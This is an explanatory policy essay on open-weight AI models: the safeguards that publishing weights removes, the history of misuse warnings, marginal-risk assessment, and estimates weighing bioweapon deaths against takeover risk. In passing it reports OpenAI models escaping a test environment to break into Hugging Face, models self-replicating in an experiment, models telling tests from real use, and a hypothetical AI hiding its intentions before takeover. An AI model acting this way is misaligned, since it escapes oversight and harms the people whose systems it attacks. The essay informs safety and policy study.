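# Open-weight AI models: near-term and long-run risks, and whether independent evaluation can replace release restrictions

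## What publishing a model's weights changes

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on machines its developer controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The most capable models at any given time, called frontier models, have mostly been closed, with open ones some months behind.

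People disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of very capable models. Opponents point out that nobody can recall a published model, and that today's safeguards against misuse fail once strangers have the weights. Supporters reply that the harms so far have been less severe than the warnings, that bans would make the world less safe, and that independent testing would work better. The dispute intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. Dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, responded with an open letter asking the government to leave open models unrestricted.

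### Weights, hardware and licences

A model's weights are numbers that training adjusts until the model turns a request into a useful answer. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The trained weights are stored as a file, which costs almost nothing to copy.

Running Kimi K3 requires far more memory than a laptop has, but a university or mid-sized company can easily afford a suitable server. The model has about 2.78 trillion parameters in a 1.56-terabyte file, according to the chipmaker AMD (2026). It uses only about 103 billion of them for each token (a word or fragment of a word), but it may use different ones for the next token, so all of them have to be in fast memory at once. AMD ran the model on a single server with eight of its data-centre chips, each with 288 gibibytes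 of memory, and checked that it answered correctly, but made no claim about speed. People without such a server can pay a provider to run the model for them. On the day the weights came out, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers already offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own prices.

People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Users must also be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Bengio and colleagues note that Llama falls short because Meta withholds the training code and attaches a restrictive licence. Kimi K3's licence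 requires large companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, though Willison credits Moonshot for describing the model only as "open weight". James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, more bluntly calls releases of this kind "open distribution" in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026).

The distinction matters less for misuse, because a person who wants to run or retrain a model needs the weights. The missing data and code mostly hamper people who want to audit or rebuild it.

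### Which safeguards survive

A closed service has several layers of protection, and publication affects each of them differently.

After a model's weights are published, its refusals still stop casual users but hardly slow determined ones. Refusals come from training the model to decline harmful requests, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove them with further training. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before and after launch, reported in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that users can undo within minutes even training designed to resist tampering. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe thousands of open text models that people have altered specifically to disable safeguards.

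Filters are separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A developer can publish them alongside the weights, but the person running the model decides whether to switch them on. UK AISI still recommends them for guarding against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and for companies that want ready-made protection in their own products.

A developer can monitor how a model is used only if requests pass through the developer's machines. When the model runs elsewhere, the developer can't see the requests and so can't use them to catch people who misuse it. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers also struggle to learn how far such a model has spread or what people do with it.

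Publishing the weights also prevents the developer from controlling access to the model through account bans and the identity checks that support them. A company that hosts the model can still monitor and expel its own customers, but they can switch to another host or run the model on a private server.

Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw them from people who have already downloaded them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues compared the two. On June 12, 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.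 Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut both off for all customers to be sure of complying, and DW reported that the government lifted the restriction about three weeks later. No government order could shut off an open model already stored on thousands of private disks. Websites that host the model can delete their copies, which deters casual users, and the developer can publish a repaired version, but nobody has to install it.

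Developers can protect a model more durably by keeping dangerous material out of its training data, so that the model doesn't learn it in the first place. In joint work with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, UK AISI found this more than ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added afterwards. It gives no guarantee, since someone who has the missing material can try to train the model on it later.

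The comparison overstates the safety of closed models if one assumes that their safeguards work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in every system it tested. Some systems' jailbreaks were much harder to find than others', mostly depending on how much effort the company had put into its defences. Thieves could also steal closed weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case as of December 2025. Publishing a model's weights therefore greatly weakens safeguards that were already imperfect, and leaves the developer unable to repair them. The resulting harm depends on what the model can do and on its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible.

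### What users and researchers gain

The most immediate benefit is privacy, because an organisation that runs a model on its own machines sends no confidential data to anyone else. Running a model locally also avoids network delays and the need for a connection. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search and rescue drone, where both matter. Users also keep the model they downloaded, whereas a provider can change or retire a closed model, and the June order showed that a government can take one away overnight. Landay treats that episode as a preview of AI access becoming a bargaining chip in trade disputes. Irreversibility is therefore a benefit as well as a danger, because a hospital or a small firm can build on an open-weight model without fear of losing it.

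Open models are also cheap, for attackers as well as other users. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared the costs of pairs of models on security tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, against $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

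Open weights increase competition by lowering costs. A company or university that could never afford to train a frontier model can adapt an open one to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. Customers also gain some leverage. Landay argues that people who use a closed service build up more history with it each year, which makes it harder to switch. Brookings worries that a handful of closed providers could capture their regulators. Landay doubts that open weights alone solve this, because users still depend on the few laboratories able to train such models. Stanford HAI quotes him as saying "we've traded one set of closed labs for another".

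Some defensive security work is easier without a provider's guardrails. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face's investigators first tried Anthropic's closed models, but the guardrails blocked much of the work because they did not distinguish analyzing an attack from launching one. A version of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 gave them useful answers. Brookings uses the case to argue that guardrails can themselves weaken security. However, this is a single incident, and a closed provider could address the problem by loosening restrictions for vetted defenders.

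Safety researchers have the most specific need for weights. They need far more than chat access to see how a model computes an answer or to test how retraining changes its behaviour. Casper and colleagues write that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let outsiders do such work on a model near the frontier, and UK AISI's own Model Transparency team relies on access to weights. But without the training data, nobody can trace a behaviour back to the material that produced it, and having more people examine a model doesn't guarantee that someone finds a flaw. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputes the industry letter on this last point. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weights models, he calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" but does not accept that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop.

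### Near-term harm and long-run danger

Near-term risk is harm that people could do with models available now or within about a year, through cyberattacks, biological attacks or abusive images. Some of this harm has already occurred. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Long-run risks come from much more capable future systems. The main ones are loss of human control over those systems and lasting concentration of power.

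Publishing a model's weights can raise near-term risk while lowering long-run risk. Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, argues that this is true of models that could help amateurs make biological weapons. He expects people to die as a result of publishing them, but he also expects publication to lower the chance of a later AI takeover, because researchers outside the companies get capable models to experiment on and the public sees what AI can do. Greenblatt grants that open weights would be much less valuable if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Open weights also help outsiders build more capable AI, which brings the danger of takeover closer. He thinks release probably does more harm than good once models can greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and keep running without human help.

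It is harder to say how open weights affect the concentration of power. They plausibly weaken the hold of a few companies on a market, but they do much less to limit the power of states. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will have stronger models than America's. According to Anthropic's statement, whether weights are public is irrelevant to that fear, because the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret.

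Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), divides the risks by how much warning they give. Criminals who hack with open models will do visible damage, and governments will then react, probably too strongly. A superintelligent system planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it was ready, so people have to prepare for that danger in advance. He therefore stays neutral on open weights and would save political effort for the takeover risk.

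This argument has a gap, because a ban that follows the first disaster stops the next release but leaves every earlier model in circulation, including the one that did the damage. That may be tolerable for hacking, since defenders can patch their systems. It is less tolerable for biology. Amodei, in Anthropic's statement, worries that a capable model could quickly help turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. Alexander concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning.

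### Restrictions and tests

People who agree about the risks can still disagree about how to respond, and "restriction" covers very different measures. A ban on publication applies to developers, and it works only before release and only where the law applies. A ban on use applies to the people who would run the model. After reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models, Amodei objected that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

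Export controls stop goods or services from crossing a border. They can cover the chips that training requires, which Amodei wants to keep from China, or access to a closed model, as in June 2026. They cannot stop the spread of weights that are already online. A delay gives defenders time to prepare. In a staged release, for instance, the developer opens the model to progressively larger groups and watches what happens. Conditions require the developer to do something before publication, such as filter the training data or submit the model for testing.

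A model's developer knows it best but also has the most to gain from a good test result. A private third party has less at stake but usually needs the developer's permission to test the model before release. Governments can also set up their own testing bodies. UK AISI has £66 million a year and access to leading models before launch. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre CAISI, has $10 million a year and is now called CAISSI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

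When a model is tested matters more for open models than for closed ones. Testing before the weights are published can still change the decision to release them, but later results are useful only for warning defenders and informing the next release decision. On July 23, 2026, four days before Kimi K3's weights came out, UK AISI and CAISI published UK AISI's preliminary assessment of the model's cyber abilities.

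Open models are also harder to test. It makes sense to test a closed model together with its safeguards, but testers of an open model have to estimate what a hostile user could get out of it after modifying it. UK AISI therefore favours audits that give testers full access and include deliberately retraining the model for harmful use. The result depends on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's full ability. UK AISI acknowledged that its cyber comparison probably understated the open models' abilities slightly because it had made no special effort at elicitation. Bengio and colleagues report that models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so tests may miss a dangerous ability.

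Testing can replace a release restriction when the results show that a model is harmless, or when a bad result persuades the developer to withhold it. Otherwise, testing does not prevent release. UK AISI is not a regulator, and developers decide whether to release their models, as techUK (2024) explained when the institute was new. A law that made release depend on passing a test would be a conditional restriction.

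Amodei's proposal raises this issue. He wants mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Alexander observes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that, as far as he can tell, Amodei doesn't explain in Anthropic's statement what should happen to those models. The tests would also need to cover every country that trains such models. Amodei accepts in the statement that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part, and thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-made biological weapons.

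## Warnings about open models from 2019 to 2024, and what followed

Supporters of open weights often point out that people have predicted disaster before. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that the alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 "came and went". If those warnings were premature, perhaps people should discount the latest one too.

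Warnings about machine-written text and pandemics were premature, given what the models of the time could do, but warnings about sexual images came true quickly.

### GPT-2 and LLaMA

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given an opening, it could write a coherent page, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. Dario Amodei and his colleagues worried in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people would use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abusive posts and spam. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model and published a much smaller one.

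OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, which gave outsiders time to study each. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the next largest 6.72, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. But when OpenAI published the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had.

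The delay probably provided little protection, because others could build the same model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that several researchers replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced plans to publish his copy. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

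The warning about GPT-2 is the clearest false alarm on record, but OpenAI made it tentatively. The company called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. In November 2019 it still expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable, and it admitted that it could not know of every threat.

In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers. On March 3, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". In June, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sent Meta a letter, which Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). They feared spam, fraud,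 malware and harassment. As an example, they wrote that ChatGPT refused to write a note from a son who needs money to get out of trouble, but LLaMA complied.

They could already cite milder misuse. People had used LLaMA to generate profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, and Stanford had withdrawn a chatbot built on the model after it gave incorrect and troubling answers.

It is hard to say whether the predicted fraud followed. Investigators can't tell from a phishing email which model wrote it, and Meta could not see what people did with their copies. The senators also acknowledged that people had used ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware and phishing, so even a rise in such crime would not have shown that LLaMA caused it. A year after the leak, 25 researchers led from Princeton and Stanford reviewed the evidence in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani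 and colleagues, 2024). They examined a study of AI-written phishing and found no analysis of how open models would get past the filters already built into email services. The warning about LLaMA was therefore unproven, though not shown to be wrong.

### Two experiments on pandemics

The 2023 warnings about biology concerned much greater harm, and researchers tried to test them. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which 17 people recruited around Boston, from complete novices to graduate students in synthetic biology, played bioterrorists trying to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus because people today have substantial immunity to it, which made the exercise less dangerous.

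Participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, Meta's own and one modified so that it no longer refused. Llama 2's largest variant was then the largest language model with public weights. The researchers used blatant requests because they wanted to simulate a future model with reliable safeguards, and reasoned that even existing safeguards would catch such requests.

Meta's version almost always refused to help, while the modified version almost always tried. No participant collected enough information to obtain the virus within one to three hours, though one came very close. False facts and invented citations wasted much of the participants' time, but all but one still found the modified version much more helpful than Meta's.

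Modifying the model cost about $200, compared with millions to train it. Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of a sufficiently capable model would spread its dangerous abilities, however good its safeguards were. They proposed holding developers who publish weights liable for catastrophes and requiring them to carry insurance.

The main weakness of the experiment is that every participant could use both models as well as the web. It therefore measured how much information the refusals withheld, but not how much AI added to an ordinary web search. Kapoor and colleagues criticized it for not comparing the models with information on the internet. The objection is serious because Gopal and colleagues had themselves found enough published material to map several ways of obtaining the virus.

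They anticipated the objection and replied that they had never claimed the information was secret. They argued that a model collects scattered material and explains it to a beginner, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible. This is plausible, but measuring how much easier the model made the task would require a comparison group with access only to the internet.

A study by the research organisation RAND, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), used red teams, groups of people who play the attacker to test a danger. The certification company AI CERTs describes teams of three that spent up to 80 hours drafting a plan for one of four scenarios. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Judges then scored each plan on whether it was biologically and operationally feasible.

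RAND concluded that the language models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. According to DailyAI, no team produced a workable plan, with or without AI.

The two results are compatible because removing the safeguards made Llama 2 willing to help, but models in 2023 could not help much. Both studies tested planning, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that information may not be the main barrier to an attack. A null result from an exercise of this size also can't rule out a small effect.

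Mouton also said that later models might close the knowledge gap. Gopal and colleagues wrote that openly releasing existing models arguably did not yet do more harm than good, but that releasing future ones would. UK AISI later found that AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, which suggests that both teams were right that the danger could grow.

### The marginal-risk framework

By early 2024 the two sides were often answering different questions. One side showed that a model could produce something dangerous, and the other replied that the same thing was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing how much risk a release adds. Some of these researchers worked for organisations that publish open models, such as Meta and EleutherAI, but they did not use the framework to dismiss every concern about open models. They applied it to digitally altered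 sexual images of adults made without their consent, with the following results.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, individuals and online groups make sexual images of public figures and people they know.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this purpose, and users of a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older technology.
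3. Establish which defences already exist. Social media platforms can remove such images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms. But the software for making them had spread widely and ran on ordinary computers.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. People had adapted open image models to depict particular individuals, and once someone shared an adapted model, non-experts could use it far more easily than Photoshop. Closed models had guardrails that their developers could enforce. Several real incidents had already harmed people.
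5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Many image models ran on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread was generally not feasible. Websites could still remove models made specifically for this abuse, and platforms could remove the images.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Better safeguards on future models would not affect those already published, and abusers could move to smaller or encrypted platforms.

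Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk of this abuse and that defending against it looked hard. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for that, defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws first, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models.

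They also checked seven published studies, each on a different threat, against the six steps. Six of the studies did not fully cover the steps. None of those six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk to society, though this did not make them wrong. The approach has since gained support, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by marginal risk.

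Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged most of their framework's limits. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it can't be used on its own to decide whether to release a model, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It also leaves out AI takeover scenarios, which they called speculative. A finding of low marginal risk under the framework therefore applies only to known kinds of misuse, not to the long-run risk of losing control.

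### Sexual images of adults and children

The one study that completed all six steps concerned computer-generated child sexual abuse material. Most of this material came from versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in August 2022. The company first offered it through a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). Users easily bypassed the filters meant to block sexual images. According to Kapoor and colleagues, pornography made with modified versions soon spread online, including images of real people who had not consented.

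Lakatos (2023), whose study Kapoor and colleagues reviewed, counted tens of millions of unique visitors to websites that offer such images and linked the growth of these services to open image models. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote in their letter that women were the subjects of 96% of pornographic deepfakes.

Thiel and colleagues (2023) found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the child abuse material on the forums they examined. This figure understates the harm. Some offenders generated new images from pictures of children who had already been abused, which victimised those children again. Moderators and police had to sort generated images from photographs of children who needed rescue, and people who possessed real photographs could claim they were computer-generated.

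The 1% figure dates from the first year or so of open image generators, so it can't show how common such images are now. Casper and colleagues found more recently that modified open-weight generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse material, but that finding doesn't show how much is made. Still, there is no serious doubt that this harm has occurred or that open weights contributed to it. Even Lambert, who thinks earlier fears about text models were exaggerated, says image models are well past the first red line.

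The images probably did damage sooner than text because little else has to happen after the model generates them. A sexual image of a real child or a non-consenting adult is harmful as soon as it exists. Someone with a plan for making a virus still has to make it, and a propagandist with a thousand generated articles still has to get people to read and believe them. Kapoor and colleagues think that distributing such articles probably costs much more than writing them.

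### Why NTIA advised monitoring

In 2023 an executive order by President Biden required the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, wrote the report. On July 30, 2024, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor powerful open-weight models but not restrict them. It valued these models because they make AI available to small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals.

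NTIA based its conclusion on marginal risk, the danger that open weights add to those of AI in general, as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions, but it did not conclude that open models were safe. It preferred "taking steps to develop the evidence base", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

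NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, evaluate it, and act if the results were bad enough. Officials would maintain a set of risk cases, including unlikely ones. According to the summary in the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, they would also track the capability lag, the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it. They would need benchmarks for deciding when to consider action, and enough expert staff to interpret the results. They could still restrict access as a last step.

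This was a reasonable response to the evidence in 2024. A ban would have given up known benefits to prevent harms that, apart from abusive images, nobody had yet measured. Restricting language models would also not have affected the image models already in circulation.

NTIA acknowledged that, under this plan, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after models with the dangerous ability already existed. If the first such model were open, that would be too late to prevent its spread. If it were closed, the government could study it and act before open models caught up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts that lag at less than a year, which is a short time to detect an ability, agree on its significance and pass a law.

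### How small increases compound

A more fundamental objection to judging releases by marginal risk, also found in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that each release may add an acceptable amount of risk while the total becomes unacceptable.

If ten successive releases each raised the risk of some attack by 5% over its level just before the release, every developer could truthfully report a small increase. But the increases would compound, leaving the risk about 63% higher than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). An attack that initially had a 1% chance each year would then have a chance of about 1.63%.

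The usual comparison doesn't capture this growth because its baseline rises with each release. When a developer assesses the tenth model, the "existing models" include the first nine, so the risk those nine added counts as background. The comparison is fair to the tenth developer, who did not publish the other nine, but it is a poor guide for a government deciding how much risk to accept overall.

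However, the example assumes that defences don't improve. If defenders cut the risk by 5% after each release, the risk after ten releases is about 2% lower than at the start. Kapoor and colleagues allow for such improvements in their fifth step. The objection therefore doesn't prove that a series of small releases must end badly, but it does mean that someone has to check whether defences are keeping up, which assessments of one model at a time will not do.

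A simple remedy is to keep the comparison with existing models but add a second one with a fixed date, such as the risk two years earlier. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) come close to this by advising developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends in capability call for a different release threshold. They work for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. They also note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives, more than two years after Kapoor and colleagues asked for this.

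### What a record of false alarms can show

People who worried about GPT-2 and Llama 2 often argued that a harm would increase because the model could produce harmful output, without addressing the obstacles attackers would still face. The record gives reason to distrust this kind of argument, so anyone who makes it about a new model should have to show that the model removes an obstacle that stops attackers.

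The record is much weaker as a forecast, partly because it contains few cases. Suppose that each of three releases had a one-in-three chance of causing serious harm. All three would be harmless about 30% of the time, so three false alarms can't show that such releases are safe. Nobody can observe most uses of an open model, so some warnings that look like false alarms may also have been followed by harms that went unnoticed.

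More importantly, the cases all involve weaker models. GPT-2 was harmless because it could do little more than write a passable page of text, so its harmlessness is hardly evidence about models that can find and exploit flaws in software. Both OpenAI and Gopal's team had predicted that the danger would grow with capability, and a harmless early model is consistent with that prediction.

This defence can be abused, because the prediction that "future models will be dangerous" has no date, so no number of harmless releases could refute it. People who issue such warnings should say which ability would make a model dangerous and how they would recognise it, so that others can check for it.

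Reassurances also go out of date. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding as low, on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and by then the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

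## An estimate that open models could cost 100,000 lives a year and still reduce long-run risk

Kapoor and colleagues left AI takeover out of their framework, so it can't be used to weigh misuse against that long-run danger. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, quantified both risks in June 2025 in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*. He estimated that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year, but judged that releasing them would probably still be worth it because it would reduce takeover risk.

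Greenblatt was reacting to Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4, a closed model. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Greenblatt expected other companies to reach that level soon if they had not already. He gave perhaps a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3, with good elicitation, had reached it.

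### Where the 100,000 deaths come from

The figure comes mostly from a small chance of a very large pandemic. Greenblatt puts COVID-19's death toll at about 30 million, and he thinks open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An extra chance of exactly 0.1% gives 30,000 expected deaths a year (0.001 × 30 million). Reaching 100,000 would require either an extra chance of about 0.33%, which is high for "somewhat more than 0.1%", or an average pandemic deadlier than COVID-19. With an extra chance of 0.15%, for example, the average pandemic would have to kill about 67 million people.

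Greenblatt gives reasons to expect a high average. A few pandemics account for most pandemic deaths, and a well-publicised attack might inspire imitators, as mass shootings do in the United States. But he doesn't show how he got from these reasons to 100,000 deaths a year, so the number is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

Greenblatt's estimate also depends on comparing release with an optimistic alternative, in which nobody publishes such models and closed ones have strong safeguards against helping with biological weapons. UK AISI jailbroke every system it tested, and a terrorist who can jailbreak a closed model gains less from an open one. To that extent, 100,000 overstates the yearly deaths that release itself would add.

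*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), by Luca Righetti of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reaches a lower figure by a more explicit method. It considers only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus. The model multiplies the number of people who could make one by the share who would try, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. Righetti estimates that if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

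That is a bigger increase than Greenblatt's, but Righetti's epidemics are much smaller, at about 2.5 million deaths each. Simulations over the plausible range of each input give about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. The 90% range for total deaths with AI is wide, from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, and includes Greenblatt's figure. If AI also helped attackers discover new viruses, Righetti's central estimate of the total would rise from 14,000 to 50,000 deaths a year.

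### How little long-run benefit would offset them

Greenblatt values the deaths at $1 million to $10 million each, including wider economic damage, for a total of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than offering the same model as a closed service. He doubts it would, so by his estimate lower prices, privacy and competition don't justify release, and the case for it depends on reducing larger dangers, above all AI takeover.

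He puts the chance of takeover at roughly 30%. Averaged over all outcomes, he expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity. With 8 billion people alive, 100,000 pandemic deaths are 0.00125% of humanity. A release would therefore offset one year of these deaths if it lowered the expected share who die from 20% to 19.99875%, a cut of only one part in 16,000.

Someone much less worried about AI gets a similar answer. If the expected share were 0.2% instead of 20%, the release would still need to lower it by 0.00125 percentage points, which is now 1/160 of the share. With Righetti's 12,000 deaths instead of Greenblatt's 100,000, the required reduction falls to 0.00015 points. If Greenblatt's toll is ten times too low, it rises to 0.0125 points, which is still tiny.

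The same arithmetic can also count against release. If open weights raised the expected share of people who die in a takeover by 0.00125 percentage points, instead of lowering it by that amount, a year of release would cause 200,000 expected deaths rather than break even. Nobody can measure a change that small in the chance of something that has never happened. The conclusion therefore depends on whether open weights lower takeover risk at all, and hardly on the figure of 100,000 deaths.

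Greenblatt thinks the gains in outside safety research and public awareness probably outweigh the help that open models give to outsiders building more capable AI. This is the decisive step in his argument, but he offers little support for it and says he won't justify it fully, because it depends on "tricky quantitative questions".

### Whether safety researchers use the models that matter

One commenter on Greenblatt's essay found little evidence that safety researchers had used the full versions of DeepSeek's R1 and V3. They mostly used models with 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. If so, developers could preserve most of the research benefit by publishing small models and withholding the largest. Small models also acquire dangerous biological abilities later than large ones, and a developer can remove biology from their training data without losing many customers. A reply pointed out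 that people did use Llama's 70-billion-parameter model, that such models could come fairly close to the frontier, and that researchers would probably move to somewhat bigger ones.

Some promising safety work doesn't need anyone else's weights. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, a 2026 explainer for policymakers, describes two examples. One is filtering dangerous biology out of the training data. In the other, researchers added texts about well-behaved AI, and misaligned behaviour fell from 45% to 9%. Both methods change the data used in a model's initial training, so researchers can't apply them to a finished model they have downloaded.

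Other work does need published weights. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, instructed models to break into a test machine and set up a working copy of themselves there. They could run the full experiment only with open models, and used Alibaba's Qwen. Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them copy Qwen's instead.

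The results also count against publishing only small models, because the smaller of two Qwen models succeeded more often. It has 27 billion parameters, ran on a single data-centre chip, and succeeded in 33% of the attempts it did not refuse. The larger model, which is slightly older and has 122 billion parameters, succeeded in 19%.

Public awareness is a weaker argument for open weights in particular, because people can see what a closed model does by using it. The two models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were closed, yet the incident became widely known. Open weights let outsiders demonstrate a danger without the developer's permission, as Air and colleagues did, but they also make others more capable. Another commenter on Greenblatt's essay said that North Korea probably can't build a frontier model from scratch but might be able to retrain an open one.

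The research benefit is therefore real, though it comes largely from models well below the frontier. This benefit makes it plausible that open weights have reduced takeover risk so far, but doesn't show that they have, because nobody has weighed this research against the capability research that the same models make possible.

### Biological ability since 2025

Greenblatt's estimate applies only to models that can significantly help amateurs. Open models clearly do well on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions of the kind that arise when a laboratory experiment goes wrong, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection gave the text-only questions to 13 open models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% and Kimi K3 scored 50.5%, while human experts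 had previously scored 21.1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on this test. Most did not expect AI to do so before 2030, but o3 already had by April 2025.

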